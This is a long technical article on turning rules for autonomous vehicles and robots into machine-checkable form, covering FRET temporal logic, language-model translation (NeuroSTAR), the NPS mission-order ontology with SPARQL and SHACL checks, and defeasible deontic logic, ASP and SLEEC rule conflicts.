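One of their examples comes from a study with the aerospace company RTX on aircraft that taxi, take off and land autonomously. If another vehicle enters the runway, a detector must notice it within ten time steps with a probability above 99.99%. With "incursion" in place of the original symbol, the FRETish sentence is "whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected". The conversion goes as follows:

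1. The timing gives `F≤10 incursionDetected`.
2. The probability field wraps this in an operator: `P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected]`.
3. The condition gives `G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])`.
4. FRET requires the whole formula to hold with probability 1: `P≥1[G(incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])]`.

The researchers considered putting the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would apply to the entire rule, but this would have let useless detectors pass. Suppose an incursion happens in one run out of 100,000. A detector that never works then satisfies "if there is an incursion, the detector notices it" in 99.999% of runs, because those runs have no incursion. In the version they chose, the probability applies after an incursion has happened, so the broken detector fails.

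The 560 stored formulas could contain mistakes, so Mavridou and colleagues tested them. They generated over 7,000 small random models, used a separate program to work out the correct result for each, and compared it with the result from PRISM, a tool that checks probabilistic formulas. This exposed an error that the researchers say a manual check could easily have missed. Under an early version of the "in mode" scope, a rule had no effect if the mode never ended. An underwater vehicle that never left its outbound mode, perhaps because it was lost on the way to Area C, could have broken the lane rule without violating the formula.

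The extended language could express 334 of 391 requirements (85%) from the literature, a public benchmark and the RTX study. Most of the rest involved time constraints that FRET doesn't support. For example, a deadline in FRET always counts from zero, so FRET cannot express a requirement that something happen between 0.5 and 2 time units from now.

### Language models as translators

FRET's users still have to rewrite every rule in FRETish. Language models can start from the original text, and Mavridou and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In one of their projects, a model produced more accurate results when it translated requirements into FRETish first than when it went straight to temporal logic, although they give no figures for this comparison.

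Measuring accuracy requires sentences paired with correct formulas. Saha and colleagues audited four published collections of such pairs and found problems that could distort the scores of earlier systems. In one collection, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data, so a system could do well by copying. In two others, many sentences had more than one reasonable meaning. One example is an instruction for a robot to go first to one place and then to another and stay there. The reference formula allows the robot to visit the second place early as well, but "first" suggests a stricter reading that forbids this. A system trained on the collection can learn which reading the reference formulas use, while a system given only the sentence has to guess. The researchers removed 60 pairs (31%) from these two collections because the strict and loose readings differed.

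They then built NeuroSTAR, which compares several proposed formulas by what they allow rather than by how they look:

1. Four generators each propose an LTLf formula from the text and a fixed list of propositions. The generators are two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each with a low and a high setting for randomness.
2. Software checks the syntax and rejects formulas that contain propositions outside the list.
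3. Software converts each formula into a finite automaton. It then computes the set of traces that only this formula accepts, and the set that this formula rejects but at least one other accepts.
4. From each set, it selects a few short traces that together cover as many of the differences as possible. In the benchmark tests, this meant at most five traces of up to five moments each.
5. Kimi K2.5 acts as a judge and decides whether the text allows the behaviour in each trace.
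6. Each generator receives these decisions, the reasons for them and the other formulas, and proposes a revision.

The process stops when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three are stable (they need few corrections) and two of these nearly agree. In the second case, NeuroSTAR returns the stable formula closest to the other stable ones.

For the order "search Area A, then take a sample", one generator might produce F(searched ∧ F sampling) and another might add ¬sampling U searched. Only the first formula accepts a run that samples both before and after the search. The judge only has to decide whether that run follows the order, which should be easier than writing a formula.

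If all the generators make the same mistake, no trace distinguishes their formulas and the process stops at once. Saha and colleagues accepted this risk because they found the generators were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one. The judge is also not fully independent, because the model used as the judge produces half of the initial formulas.

The next table shows the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference formula. "Plain prompting" is the average for the same models with the same number of examples but no comparison of automata. AdaRule is an earlier system that learns translation guidelines from training data.

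| Test set | NeuroSTAR | Plain prompting | AdaRule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 87.8 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| SynthNL | 75.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| SpecNL | 92.9 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| LangNL | 94.1 | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| ConfoNL without ambiguous order | 96.4 | 93.4 | 88.1 |
| SynthNL without ambiguous order | 100.0 | 97.4 | 81.6 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best system, based on the comparison with AdaRule in the last two rows. NeuroSTAR's largest gain over plain prompting is 5.4 points, and on one set it does slightly worse. Removing the ambiguous sentences makes a much bigger difference, raising plain prompting on SynthNL from 76.5% to 97.4%. Most of the apparent errors there were therefore probably disagreements about what the English meant.

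### A test on real driving law

Benchmark sentences are much simpler than real rules. The sections of Virginia's driving code that Saha and colleagues studied average 273 words, compared with nine for the sentences in ConfoNL. The four generators' first formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the ConfoNL sentences but for only 25% of the sections.

Earlier work had identified 114 sections that apply to automated vehicles and formalised six of them by hand. The researchers ran NeuroSTAR on the other 108. No list of propositions existed, so they used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write one with 352 entries. NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 sections. One formula was trivially true, which left 106 to review.

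These sections had no reference formulas, and comparing a long formula with a long legal text takes a long time. So for each formula, software produced one of the shortest traces that violated it. Two of the researchers judged whether the behaviour in the trace clearly broke the law, and a third decided if they disagreed. The behaviour clearly broke the law for 89 of the 106 sections (84%).

Passing this test is necessary for a correct formula, because a correct formula rejects only unlawful behaviour. It is not sufficient, because the reviewers saw only one of the traces that each formula rejects and none of those that it accepts. Two wrong versions of the lane rule show what can slip through:

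- G(far ∧ deep) is too strict, since it requires the vehicle to be both far away and deep. The shortest violations last one moment, in which the vehicle is only far away, only deep, or neither. Only the last of these breaks the real rule, so if software picks one of the three at random, the wrong formula passes one time in three.
- F(far ∨ deep) is too weak, since one good moment is enough to satisfy it. It rejects only runs in which the vehicle is never far away or deep, and all of those break the real rule. This formula therefore passes every time.

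The second kind of error affects the paper's main example, a section about emergency vehicles. When one approaches with its lights and siren on, other drivers must pull over "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" and stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. NeuroSTAR's formula correctly includes the exception for the officer, but it replaces the quoted phrase with "eventually". A driver who blocks an ambulance for a mile, lets it pass and parks at the roadside ten minutes later would satisfy the formula, because the car is then stopped and the ambulance is no longer approaching. A review of accepted traces could have revealed this error.

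Saha and colleagues identify missing propositions as the most common limitation. One section defines aggressive driving through a list of behaviours, such as speeding and following too closely. The generated formula is G ¬ego_aggressive_driving, where "ego" means the vehicle under test. This is not wrong, but whoever defines the proposition must still decide how to recognise aggressive driving. The formulas also often omitted speed limits, distances and the names of particular roads, because the list of propositions had no entries for them.

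### Translation into executable rules

Legal rules can also be translated into Prolog instead of temporal formulas. Prolog is a programming language in which a rule states a conclusion and the conditions under which it follows. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, taking the rules from German court decisions about solid white lines.

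The method uses one long prompt with four stages. The model first identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It then describes the traffic scene, including facts that are implicit in the rule. In the third stage it writes the Prolog code, and in the fourth it presents everything in a fixed format so a person can check each step.

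One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The resulting code prohibits overtaking if both vehicles are in the same lane, the adjacent lane carries oncoming traffic, a solid white line separates the lanes, and the driver uses the oncoming lane to overtake. Most of these conditions come from the model's description of the scene, not from the original sentence. Adding them makes the rule usable but can also change its scope. For example, the code would miss a driver who crosses the line to pass a tractor moving along the verge, because it requires both vehicles to be in the same lane and the original sentence doesn't.

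The four-stage prompt produced correct code for 15 of the 20 rules (75%). A prompt with 19 worked examples and no stages produced correct code for 12 (60%), and the same kind of prompt did so for 11 (55%) when people had first rewritten the rules in more regular English. These results differ by only one to four rules. They aren't comparable with NeuroSTAR's scores because the rules, the output language and the standard of correctness all differ.

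The choice of output language depends on the question the rule will be used to answer. Prolog suits questions about whether an action is allowed in a given situation, whereas temporal logic suits questions about a whole run. Defeasible deontic logic suits bodies of rules with many exceptions, and Zin and colleagues mention LegalRuleML, a file format for legal rules that software can convert into this logic. The CODORD programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, similarly aims to turn obligations, permissions and prohibitions stated in ordinary language into logic that software can reason with.

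### Which errors remain

The routes differ in the mistakes that they prevent:

| Error | Patterns | FRETish | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid formula | cannot occur if software fills in the template | cannot occur | a syntax check catches it |
| Wrong temporal operator | occurs if the engineer picks the wrong pattern | occurs if the writer picks the wrong scope, condition or timing | occurs, and comparing candidates helps only when they differ |
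| Ambiguous source text | the engineer has to choose a reading | the writer has to choose a reading | the model may choose one without telling anyone |
| Wrong or missing proposition | can occur | can occur | can occur |

The last row matters most in practice, because a formula with a wrong proposition can look reasonable. The corpus that Etumi and colleagues published contains a likely example. An aircraft requirement states that at least one side of the cockpit must be the "pilot flying" side, meaning the side in control. The FRETish version requires `PilotFlying <= 1`. If this variable counts the sides in control, the rule requires at most one, so a cockpit with nobody in control satisfies it. FRET translates the sentence as written and cannot detect a reversed inequality.

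Under another requirement in the corpus, the Perseverance rover's software will prepare and send its landing images only once the rover is safely on the ground. The FRETish version requires the software to do this right after a safe landing, but doesn't forbid it from also doing so earlier. The translation loses the condition expressed by "only", much as the kitchen and office example lost the order of the rooms. The Ordered Visit pattern includes that condition, but an engineer would have to recognise that a rule about sending images has the same form as a rule about visiting places.

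Finding such errors requires someone who knows what the rule was for. In the RTX study, Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing with the company whether the formulas for 21 requirements matched the intended meaning. That is almost an hour and a half per requirement, even though FRET converts a sentence in milliseconds.

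## Knowledge bases: mission orders as data that can be queried

A temporal formula can require the underwater vehicle to stay clear of the shipping lane, but it does not record which sensors can check the rule, whether this vehicle carries them, or which goal comes next if the vehicle is about to break the rule. Engineers can keep such information in a knowledge base, a store of facts that programs can query and draw conclusions from. The NPS researchers did this with their mission orders.

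### Triples, classes and inference

A triple is a fact with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. Turtle, a common notation for triples, can describe part of the first goal of the mission like this:

```
:Goal1  a                     meo:Goal ;
        meo:hasNextOnSucceed  :Goal2 ;
        meo:hasNextOnFail     :Goal3 .
```

These lines contain three triples about Goal 1. Goal 1 belongs to the class of goals, leads to Goal 2 if it succeeds, and leads to Goal 3 if it fails. The prefix "meo" stands for the Mission Execution Ontology, the vocabulary that NPS created for mission orders.

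An ontology defines classes, such as missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations between them. It also contains axioms, from which a program called a reasoner can infer new triples. The NPS ontology includes these:

- A mission includes the goal it starts with.
- If one goal follows another and a third follows that one, the third also follows the first.
- A constraint that applies to a mission applies to every goal in it.

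The constraint on safety equipment covers the whole underwater mission, so the planner records it once and the reasoner infers that it applies to each of the five goals.

### Orders that a program can run

Commanders' orders are first written in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format with a fixed vocabulary for tasks such as searching and sampling. The orders state what the vehicle must achieve and leave the details to its software. For example, a search order can specify a 500 m by 3,000 m rectangle and a required detection probability of 0.8, and the software plans the path.

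Brutzman and Blais (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a conference talk, show the five-goal mission in simplified AVCL. Each goal names its successors:

| Goal | After success | After failure | Possible sequences from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
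| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | mission complete | mission aborted | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The last column counts the complete sequences of outcomes and is easiest to read from the bottom. The return either succeeds or fails, which gives two sequences. Both outcomes of Goal 4 lead to the return, so there are four sequences from Goal 4. Continuing upwards gives 18 for the whole mission.

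The NPS researchers describe the execution of such orders mathematically as a mission execution automaton. Its main parts are a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set of final states F and two functions:

- γ: Q → commands. This function gives the command for each state, such as "search Area A".
- δ: (Q ∖ F) × responses → Q. This function gives the next state for each response in each state that is not final.

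In state q, the program issues the command γ(q), waits for a response r and moves to the state δ(q, r). It repeats this until it reaches a final state. The automaton generalises the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by replacing the machine's tape with an outside agent that receives commands and returns responses.

This agent can be a vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard. The same program can therefore run the mission at sea and rehearse it on land, where someone types "succeed" or "fail" after each command. In Prolog, the general program is only 14 lines long and this mission's orders are 28.

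### Rehearsing every sequence

A commander could go through all 18 sequences in an afternoon and might find some of them surprising. The vehicle searches Area B in 16 of them, including every one where the search of Area A fails. But if the search of Area A succeeds and the sampling then fails, the vehicle goes home without searching Area B. The commander may have a good reason for this, or it may be a mistake in the orders.

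The final message can also be misleading. Nine sequences end with "mission complete", but only one of them achieves every goal. In another, both searches fail, the meeting fails, and the vehicle never takes a sample, but the mission still counts as complete because the vehicle comes home.

These orders have no separate response for a vehicle that is about to violate a constraint. The NPS researchers later added an impending violation as a third outcome, because it may call for a different next step from an ordinary failure. In their revised mission, a vehicle that fails its search of Area A goes on to search Area B, but one that is about to violate a constraint while searching Area A goes directly to the meeting in Area C.

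A third outcome increases the number of sequences. Five goals with three outcomes each allow at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences if no goal can repeat, but 20 goals allow up to about 3.5 billion. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the top level of a mission small. A person can still test a larger mission one branch at a time, since 20 goals have only 60 branches, but may miss a bad combination of branches.

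Software can take over much of this work. The project's web page, NPS's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, describes a Python program that Jon Cefalu demonstrated in December 2020. The program runs through every variation of a mission and detects loops. Cefalu also connected a mission against pirates to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game based on the language model GPT-3. The game's replies were sometimes outlandish.

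Loops are a harder problem than size because a mission with a loop has no longest sequence. The original method forbids them at the top level, but some later missions need them. For example, a vehicle that tracks a lifeboat must keep checking on it until help arrives. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a longer report with the same title as the talk, lists conditions that can end a loop, such as a time limit, a maximum number of repetitions or low power. It leaves exactly how to express these conditions in AVCL to future work.

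### What the published queries check

The project checks orders in several steps:

1. Software checks that the AVCL file uses the permitted vocabulary and structure.
2. A conversion program turns the file into triples. Similar programs produce test versions in Lisp and Prolog.
3. A build script runs a set of queries on the triples of each mission.
4. The script writes the conversions, queries and responses to a log, which the project keeps under version control.

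The log serves as a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. If someone edits the orders and accidentally redirects a branch, the new log differs from the old one. The conversion program also needs testing, because a mistake in it would make the queries check different orders from those the vehicle carries out.

The queries use SPARQL, the standard query language for triples. A SPARQL query is a pattern of triples in which names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the answer lists every way to fill them in. This query finds the first goal of each mission:

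```
SELECT ?mission ?goal
WHERE { ?mission meo:startsWith ?goal }
```

NPS has published three queries for missions and the responses for five example missions:

- The first lists all goals with their descriptions and branches.
- The second finds the initial goal.
- The third finds goals that can follow themselves. It needs a reasoner, because a loop may pass through several other goals before it returns.

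These queries check the structure of a mission. In July 2026, the project page still listed "future queries" that would check whether a mission has the constraints it needs. The project's code repository may contain newer work.

In two of the five example missions, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radar signals. Under the first mission's orders, the unmanned defenders attack immediately, which the researchers call a war crime. The second mission's orders require them to identify the ship and get a human's permission before using lethal force. None of the three queries shows that the first mission lacks the permission requirement, though a careful reader might notice the difference in the list of branches.

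### Why a reasoner accepts a missing constraint

A reasoner cannot fill this gap by itself. Ontology languages such as OWL, which NPS uses, make the open-world assumption, which treats an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false. This assumption works less well for mission orders than for the web. Another web page may supply a missing fact, but a vehicle cannot obey a constraint that is missing from its orders.

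The NPS ontology allows a mission to have no constraints at all. Requiring at least one would not help, because the reasoner would infer that some constraint exists that is not named in the data. The ontology also requires exactly one starting goal. If a planner enters two by mistake, the reasoner infers that both names refer to the same goal, unless the data specify that they are different.

The assumption also affects checks on the vehicle. The NPS researchers wanted a rule that a vehicle can perform a mission only if it can identify violations of every constraint. They found it difficult to make OWL infer from a vehicle's abilities whether it qualifies, but the reverse inference was easy. If an engineer records that the vehicle can perform the mission, the reasoner infers that it can identify every violation. An unfounded claim about the vehicle would then lead the reasoner to infer further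 claims instead of reporting an error.

SPARQL can search for missing facts because its NOT EXISTS operator treats whatever is absent from the data as false. Suppose that the planners add a class called OutboundGoal, which contains Goals 1 to 4, where the shipping-lane rule applies. This query finds outbound goals without the rule:

```
SELECT ?goal
WHERE {
  ?goal a :OutboundGoal .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { :LaneRule meo:appliesTo ?goal }
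}
```

If a planner forgot to apply the lane rule to the search of Area B, the query would return Goal 3. A query for goals with no constraints would miss this error, because the constraints on the whole mission still cover Goal 3. The first query works only because someone has recorded which goals need the lane rule. For the hospital ship, someone would also have to record that every goal involving lethal force needs human permission.

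SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a web standard for such requirements. Planners store each requirement as a "shape" alongside the data, and a program called a validator reports every item that fails to meet it. The same requirement looks like this:

```
:OutboundGoalShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :OutboundGoal ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path [ sh:inversePath meo:appliesTo ] ;
    sh:hasValue :LaneRule ;
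    sh:message "The lane rule must apply to this goal."
  ] .
```

The shape selects all outbound goals, looks up the constraints that apply to each and requires the lane rule to be among them. SPARQL can express the same check, but SHACL adds a standard report that identifies the faulty item and the requirement it breaks. SHACL also has built-in conditions for the number of values, data types and ranges. For example, a shape could require each mission to have exactly one starting goal. If two are recorded under different names, SHACL counts both instead of assuming that they are the same goal. With either language, the planners should run the reasoner first if they want a constraint on the whole mission to apply to each goal.

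### How far commanders can trust validated orders

The NPS project claims that well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that qualified systems will do what they are told and "will not do what they are forbidden to do". Brutzman and colleagues say that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders.

Their experience with two underwater vehicles supports part of this claim. The first, Phoenix, used Prolog to derive its actions from general rules and facts. It worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that they could not, in general, prove such missions correct. Its successor, Aries, used a finite set of states, and they could check its missions by going through every possible outcome. But neither vehicle's mission software included ethical constraints. By 2020, the researchers had demonstrated the version with three outcomes in a simulated rescue of a sailor who had fallen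 overboard.

The claim's main weakness is its assumption that each vehicle recognises its own successes, failures and impending violations. Rehearsal shows what the vehicle will do after each report, but not whether the report will be true. If a faulty sonar misses half of Area A and the vehicle reports a successful search, the automaton correctly moves on to sampling. If the vehicle does not notice that it is approaching the shipping lane, the automaton never takes the branch for violations.

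Even fairly reliable reports leave considerable doubt about a whole mission. If each of the five reports has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The NPS design reduces one kind of error by setting a time limit, so a search that never finishes counts as a failure. The limit does not help when the vehicle wrongly reports success.

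The ontology cannot show how reliably a vehicle identifies violations of a constraint. If a record states that one of the vehicle's features can test the constraint, the reasoner infers that the vehicle can identify violations of it. The record has no field for how often the test fails or in which sea conditions.

The claim therefore depends largely on the word "qualified". Brutzman and colleagues recommend a formal qualification process for unmanned systems, with tests in simulation and at sea. They propose four levels, from rescuing a sailor close to the ship to using force against a deceptive adversary. Until a vehicle has passed such tests, validated orders justify confidence in the sequence of goals but much less in how the vehicle behaves while pursuing them.

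### Adding uncertainty and resources

Some knowledge-based methods include the uncertainty that the NPS ontology leaves out. KnowLang, a language by Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey, describes what a system knows about itself and its surroundings. Its policies link situations to possible actions and can give each action a probability, which the system updates as it learns how well the action works. For the underwater vehicle, a policy might link a failed sampling attempt to trying again or moving on. The vehicle could then adapt, but a commander could no longer rehearse a fixed set of branches. The evidence for KnowLang is mainly worked case studies, including one on the BepiColombo mission to Mercury. They show that engineers can express such knowledge, but they are weak evidence of how well a vehicle would perform with it.

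Figat, Mackey and Ingham (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis*, use an ontology earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to build. Their method, RS(TM)², starts from a general objective. The designer describes the robots' surroundings, resources, constraints and capabilities, first for the whole mission, then for each robot and finally for parts such as the gripper. The ontology also includes affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. For example, a robot with a gripper can pick up a box small enough to grasp.

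The designer then turns each description into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A place may stand for a condition, such as "box available", and a token in it means the condition is true. Transitions stand for actions, such as stacking a box, and move the tokens. In this version, actions take a random amount of time and use up resources such as energy. An action can start only if it has the tokens it needs and enough resources to finish.

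Figat and colleagues demonstrate the method on a task in which robots must stack three green boxes on a red one within ten minutes and keep 10% of their energy in reserve. They ran the Petri nets many times with different random values. One robot finished within the time limit in 72% of runs, and adding robots raised this to 93%. A fourth robot did not help because there were only three boxes to stack. Larger teams also used more energy because the robots had to wait for each other at the tower.

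They also calculate how spare parts affect the chance that at least one robot works. If device i works with probability pᵢ and the robot carries kᵢ copies, of which it needs one, the probability that it has a working copy is

dᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^kᵢ.

For N identical robots, of which the mission needs one, the probability that the mission is possible is

1 − (1 − d₁ × d₂ × …)^N.

If a robot needs four devices and each works with a probability of 0.9, a robot with one of each works with a probability of about 66%. Adding a second identical robot raises the chance that at least one works to 88%, while giving a single robot two of each device raises its chance of working to 96%. These figures hold only if devices fail independently. Figat and colleagues warn that too many spare parts in one robot can undermine that independence, because a fault may spread through shared connections.

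The method's final output is a specification from which software generates the robots' control code. The researchers tested this code in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Successful runs in their timing tests took 298 to 472 seconds, depending on how often the control programs updated. When all the programs updated only five times a second, the robot failed. The robot worked reliably with boxes of 10 to 15 cm, but smaller ones tended to slip from the gripper and it could not lift larger ones.

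The researchers attribute the slips, collisions and failed lifts to the descriptions, which listed what the robot could do with a box but not what could go wrong. Petri nets and NPS missions share this limitation, because neither can include a failure that nobody has thought of. The Petri nets' percentages also depend on the durations and failure rates the designer enters.

The published evidence for RS(TM)² so far comes from this one simulated task. The simulator gave the robots their own exact positions and those of the boxes, so the tests do not show how well the method works when perception is inaccurate.

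## Exceptions, conflicts and priorities between rules

The underwater vehicle must stay at least 1,000 m away from every surface contact it has detected. Suppose one contact is a sinking fishing boat, and the commander also wants the vehicle to bring a life raft to the people on board. (This exception is illustrative and does not come from the NPS orders.) The vehicle cannot both keep its distance and deliver the raft, so the orders have to specify which rule takes priority.

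### Why joining the rules with "and" fails

As temporal formulas, the two rules are

G(contact → distance ≥ 1000)

G(distress → F(distance ≤ 50))

where "distress" means that people on the contact need rescue. If the vehicle still detects the boat as it approaches, every run with a boat in distress violates at least one of the formulas. Their conjunction is therefore false for a careful rescue, for a vehicle that ignores the people and for one that rams the boat. A monitor would give all three runs the same verdict, and a planner that has to satisfy the conjunction would find no plan.

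Maximising robustness does not resolve the conflict between the two rules. If the vehicle's closest approach to the people is d metres, the first rule has a robustness of d − 1000 and the second has 50 − d. When the rules are joined by "and", their combined robustness is the smaller of these values, which is largest when d = 525. A planner that maximises robustness would therefore stop the vehicle 525 m from the people, where it breaks the first rule and is too far away to satisfy the second.

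Adding the exception to the first formula as a condition, G((contact ∧ ¬distress) → distance ≥ 1000), allows the rescue but does not help with duties that arise after a violation. Suppose the commander adds that a vehicle must withdraw if it has come too close without good reason. By then the vehicle has made the conjunction of the rules false, and withdrawing cannot make it true again. Under this formula, a vehicle that withdraws at once is as bad as one that stays all day.

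Standard deontic logic, which adds an operator O for "it is obligatory that", also works poorly here. O p is true if p holds in every situation where all duties are kept. The vehicle never comes close in those situations, so O(close → withdraw) is trivially true, and so is O(close → speed up). Logicians call a duty that applies after a violation a contrary-to-duty obligation. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, list such duties among the well-documented difficulties of standard deontic logics. They illustrate exceptions with an example from Plato: people should return what they borrow, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

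### Defeasible deontic logic

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use defeasible deontic logic to constrain a simulated robot arm. They define a body of law as a triple (F, R, >):

- F is a set of facts, such as "contact" or "close".
- R is a set of rules. A strict rule, a → c, always gives its conclusion when its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, a ⇒ c, does so unless a stronger conflicting rule also applies.
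- The superiority relation, >, states which rules are stronger than which others.

A defeasible rule can also impose an obligation (⇒O) or grant a permission (⇒P). The expression b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that b₁ is obligatory, but if the facts show that b₁ has been violated, b₂ replaces it as the obligation.

The contact rule and the rescue exception need two rules and one priority:

r₁: contact ⇒O ¬close ⊗ withdraw

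r₂: contact, distress ⇒P close

r₂ > r₁

Here "close" means within 1,000 m. The verdict depends on the facts:

| Step | Facts: contact, close | Facts: contact, close, distress |
|---|---|---|
| Does r₁ apply? | yes | yes |
| Does r₂ apply? | no | yes |
| Which rule prevails? | r₁, since nothing opposes it | r₂, since r₂ > r₁ |
| Duty to stay away | in force and violated | not in force |
| Duty to withdraw | in force | not in force |
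| Verdict | unlawful approach, and the vehicle must withdraw | lawful approach |

Attaching the duty to withdraw to r₁ matters because a separate rule, contact, close ⇒O withdraw, would also apply during a rescue and send the vehicle away from the people. To prevent this, the exception would need priority over both r₁ and the separate rule. In the robot-arm experiment, two separate rules close off the same part of the table, and Waldner and colleagues rank the exception above both.

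The encoding also specifies whether the rule permits an action or requires it, which an English sentence can leave unclear. Rule r₂ only permits the vehicle to approach, so a vehicle that stays 1,000 m away while the boat sinks still complies. A commander who wants a rescue has to replace P (permission) with O (obligation).

If two conflicting rules apply and neither is stronger, defeasible logic normally draws neither conclusion. Without r₂ > r₁, the vehicle would have no duty to stay away and no explicit permission to approach. Piazza and Sabatini think this cautious approach discards too many valid obligations. They prefer a "credulous" approach, which accepts each conclusion that belongs to at least one consistent combination of rules. This keeps both options, so someone still has to choose between them before the vehicle can act.

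### Running such rules with answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing rules so that a program, called a solver, computes every consistent set of conclusions. Each such set is an answer set. In the following code, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
keep_away     :- contact, not exception.
exception     :- distress.
violation     :- keep_away, close.
must_withdraw :- violation.
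```

From the facts "contact" and "close", the solver derives that the vehicle has to keep away, has violated this duty and must withdraw. Adding the fact "distress" removes all three conclusions. Another exception can be added with one line, such as `exception :- ordered_closer.`, without changing the contact rule.

Here, `not` means that the program cannot prove something. If the vehicle's camera fails to recognise people in the water, `distress` is missing from the facts and the vehicle keeps away. ASP's stronger negation, `-distress`, requires evidence that nobody is in distress. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) bases its treatment of duties on this difference. If the first line had `-distress` in place of `not exception`, the vehicle could approach any ship whose condition it did not know. The right version depends on whether a missed rescue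 or an unnecessary approach is worse.

Gupta and colleagues represent an obligation as a constraint that rules out answer sets. If p is obligatory whenever q is true, the constraint is `:- q, not p.` This suits planning, where the software is still choosing its actions. If a vehicle has already come too close, a constraint against being close would by itself leave no answer set. A program that has to handle violations therefore needs rules that derive conclusions such as `must_withdraw`. Waldner and colleagues ran their rules with an ASP implementation of defeasible deontic logic and report 16.6 ms of reasoning per decision.

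### SLEEC rules

Lawyers and ethicists are unlikely to write superiority relations, so researchers at the University of York designed a language with them. It covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define its syntax and meaning. A rule for the underwater vehicle could be:

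```
ContactRule when ContactTooClose then Withdraw within 2 minutes
            unless peopleInDanger then StartRescue
```

The rule has a trigger (ContactTooClose), a response (Withdraw), a deadline and one exception. Names that start with a capital letter are events, and those that start with a small letter are measures, which are values the system can look up at any time. A writer can also add "otherwise" to a deadline, with a second response for when the first does not happen in time.

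SLEEC rules describe responses to events, so they are less suited to invariants. The language does allow a ban, as in "then not GoHome within 5 minutes", but every ban needs a time limit because an unlimited one would permanently disable an ability. Experts who tried the language called this one of its main restrictions.

If a rule has several "unless" clauses, the last one whose condition is true takes effect. For example, a rule for a robot that helps people dress allows two minutes for the task, unless the room is below 19 °C, in which case it allows 90 seconds, unless the room is below 17 °C, in which case it allows 60 seconds. At 16 °C both conditions are true, so the limit is 60 seconds. Swapping the two clauses would make the limit at 16 °C 90 seconds, and the 60-second clause would never take effect.

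Some earlier work treated "unless" as "or", which does not capture the order of priority between exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule that a care robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The second exception overrides the first, so the robot must open the curtains for a user who is both undressed and distressed. With "or", the rule could become "open or undressed or distressed" or "(open or undressed) and (open or distressed)", but neither formula requires the robot to open the curtains in that case. The formulas also differ from each other. If the user is undressed but calm, the first allows the robot to leave the curtains closed and the second does not.

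Even specialists can misread a chain of clauses. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, give a rule for a robot that supervises exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Its clauses, in order, require the robot to encourage a patient who has stopped early, to ask what is wrong if it has already encouraged them, and to suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems. They describe the last clause as applying only after the robot has encouraged the patient, but by their own definition it takes effect as soon as its condition is true, which is probably better for the patient.

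### Finding conflicts and redundant rules

Two SLEEC rules conflict if some sequence of events leaves no way to obey both. To find such sequences, Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process, a mathematical description of the sequences of events that the rule allows. The notation is tock-CSP, in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The tool then does the following:

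1. It selects pairs of rules that mention at least one event in common. Other pairs cannot conflict.
2. It runs the two processes in parallel, so that a shared event can happen only if both rules allow it.
3. A model checker called FDR searches for a point at which no event is possible, or at which time can pass but nothing else can ever happen.

In one example, a firefighting drone must go home within a minute if its battery becomes critical and the air is below 25 °C. After sounding its alarm, it must not go home for five minutes, so that people at its base don't have to listen to it. FDR finds a conflict in which the battery becomes critical, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and the drone reaches its one-minute deadline while the ban is still in force.

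A rule is redundant if another rule already excludes everything it excludes. For example, "sound the alarm" adds nothing to "sound the alarm within 2 seconds" if both have the same trigger. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but someone may later change one rule and forget the other.

Five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology wrote rules for the drone and the dressing robot. The researchers added some of their own and checked both sets:

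| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
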